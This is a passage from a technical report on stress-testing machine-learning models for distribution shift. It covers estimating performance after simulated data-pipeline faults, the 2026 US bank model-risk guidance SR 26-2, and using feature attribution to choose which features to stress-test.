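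This prospective test uses real labels to estimate the damage from a reversed association before any hospital changes its equipment. But the user must name the association in advance, and the data must include every combination of machine and diagnosis. Reweighting cannot make up for a missing combination, such as sick patients recorded on machine A. The published tests cover only classification, and the EEG data may include recordings of the same patient in both the training and test sets.

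### Reproducing faults on labelled data

Changed inputs generally lack labels, except when the change simulates a fault in the data pipeline. If a database error sets a customer's recorded activity to zero, the customer is no more likely to cancel a subscription than before. A tester can therefore introduce the same error into old data and keep the old labels.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* why such faults must be distinguished from real changes in the population. Without using the new labels, they estimated the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. The table gives the average error of each estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

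| What changed | Assume nothing changed | Reweight old cases | Match cases by optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| An error set activity to zero for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting works well when the population changes, while optimal transport works well when the records themselves change. Either method can do worse than assuming no change if it is used for the wrong kind. The error of 0.41 confirms the concern about XPE, which transfers labels much as optimal transport does and has the same weakness when the population changes.

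Their own method both reproduces the known faults on old labelled data and reweights the cases to match the new population, using only variables that the faults didn't affect. They tested it on 15 datasets with simulated faults, such as missing values, outdated records and changed units. When values were missing from the music data, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming no change. It was usually the best method, but assuming no change did slightly better for F1 on loan data with missing values.

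The method can also estimate how much a repair would help. In a twelve-week simulation with five faults, an error in matching user profiles affected many customers in week 6, but fixing it would have helped little. Correcting the payment-type codes would have helped most. A monitor that ranked problems by the size of the change in the data could therefore have directed engineers to the wrong problem.

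In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply and the method did not detect it. The share of users who cancelled had nearly doubled since the previous week, for reasons the researchers could not establish. The method assumes that users with the same recorded characteristics behave as they did before, so it can't detect this kind of concept shift. The experiments also mostly assume that engineers have correctly identified every fault, and Leest and colleagues have not tried the method on a live system.

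The method was designed for shifts that have already begun, but a developer could introduce the same faults before deployment. Running the model with each feature missing, delayed or in the wrong units would show which failures it could tolerate.

### What bank supervisors expect

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. SR 11-7 had shaped how US banks tested their models since 2011. The OCC and the FDIC issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026; FDIC, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

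The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices. It covers conventional statistical models and most machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI. According to the consultancy CRA's briefing *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the agencies plan to request information on those systems, and other countries' approaches are increasingly different.

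The guidance asks for more rigorous testing of models that are more complex or matter more to the bank. It gives the following examples of good practice:

- **During development**, banks may test models on cases or periods not used in training, compare alternative assumptions and check the quality of the data.
- **During validation**, people with enough expertise and independence examine the model's design and compare its predictions with real outcomes.
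- **After deployment**, banks monitor whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

The guidance gives explanations a small role. It says that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating a model's theory. It recommends no particular measure, so a bank may use SHAP but doesn't have to. Its sections on testing and validation don't mention stress tests, though other rules require them. Deza and colleagues cite Basel III, the international banking standard, which includes tests based on past catastrophes.

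A bank could follow all these examples without testing how its model responds to a feature that has barely varied. Testing on a later period comes closest to doing this, but it covers only shifts that happened in that period.

### Choosing what to test

A stress test has a clear advantage over attribution for assessing shifts that haven't happened yet. A developer who wants to know what would happen if the standard deviation of x₂ rose to 1 can run the model on such inputs and measure how much x₂'s influence grows, which attribution scores from the training data can't predict. But this works only if she thinks to test x₂ and chooses a large enough change. A search can suggest scenarios she hadn't considered, but only those that fall within the limits she sets and that the search method is able to reach.

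Testing one feature at a time usually takes little compute. With 20 features, eight values for each and 1,000 cases, it takes 160,000 model evaluations. Testing every pair takes about 12 million, and every group of three about 584 million. The number of evaluations grows exponentially as combinations get larger, as with the query method of Bilodeau and colleagues, so the developer has to choose which combinations to test.

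Attribution can help a tester choose which features to stress. If a feature strongly influences the model's predictions on the training data, the model will probably respond strongly when that feature is missing or wrong, so it should be among the first to test in combination with others. Large attributions in a few cases can reveal a rare trigger that doesn't show up in the average. Features that equally accurate models use to very different degrees also deserve attention, because the training data don't determine how a model will behave when features that were correlated in training no longer are.

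Attribution can also describe the conditions under which a model has failed. In *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to predict when a forecasting model would make large errors. They summarised each of 49,794 monthly series with statistics such as its trend, and created extra examples of failure because large errors were rare. Shapley values for the second model showed which characteristics made failure more likely. A tester could build scenarios around these characteristics, but the second model can learn only from the kinds of failure that have already occurred.

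Using low scores to exclude features is much riskier. Suppose a team tests only features that account for at least 10% of total influence. In the linear example, x₂ accounts for 9%, so the team would skip the feature whose influence is about to grow fifty-fold. The term 5·max(0, x₂ − 1) would be even easier to miss. A low score would justify skipping a feature only if the team also knew that the feature's value couldn't change much or that the model couldn't respond strongly to the change.

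It therefore seems sensible to test every feature on its own, whatever its attribution score, over a range chosen by someone who understands what the feature measures. The team can then use the scores to select combinations of features to test, and reserve some tests for random combinations. If a random combination of low-scoring features changes the output a lot, the scores were a poor guide to what needed testing.
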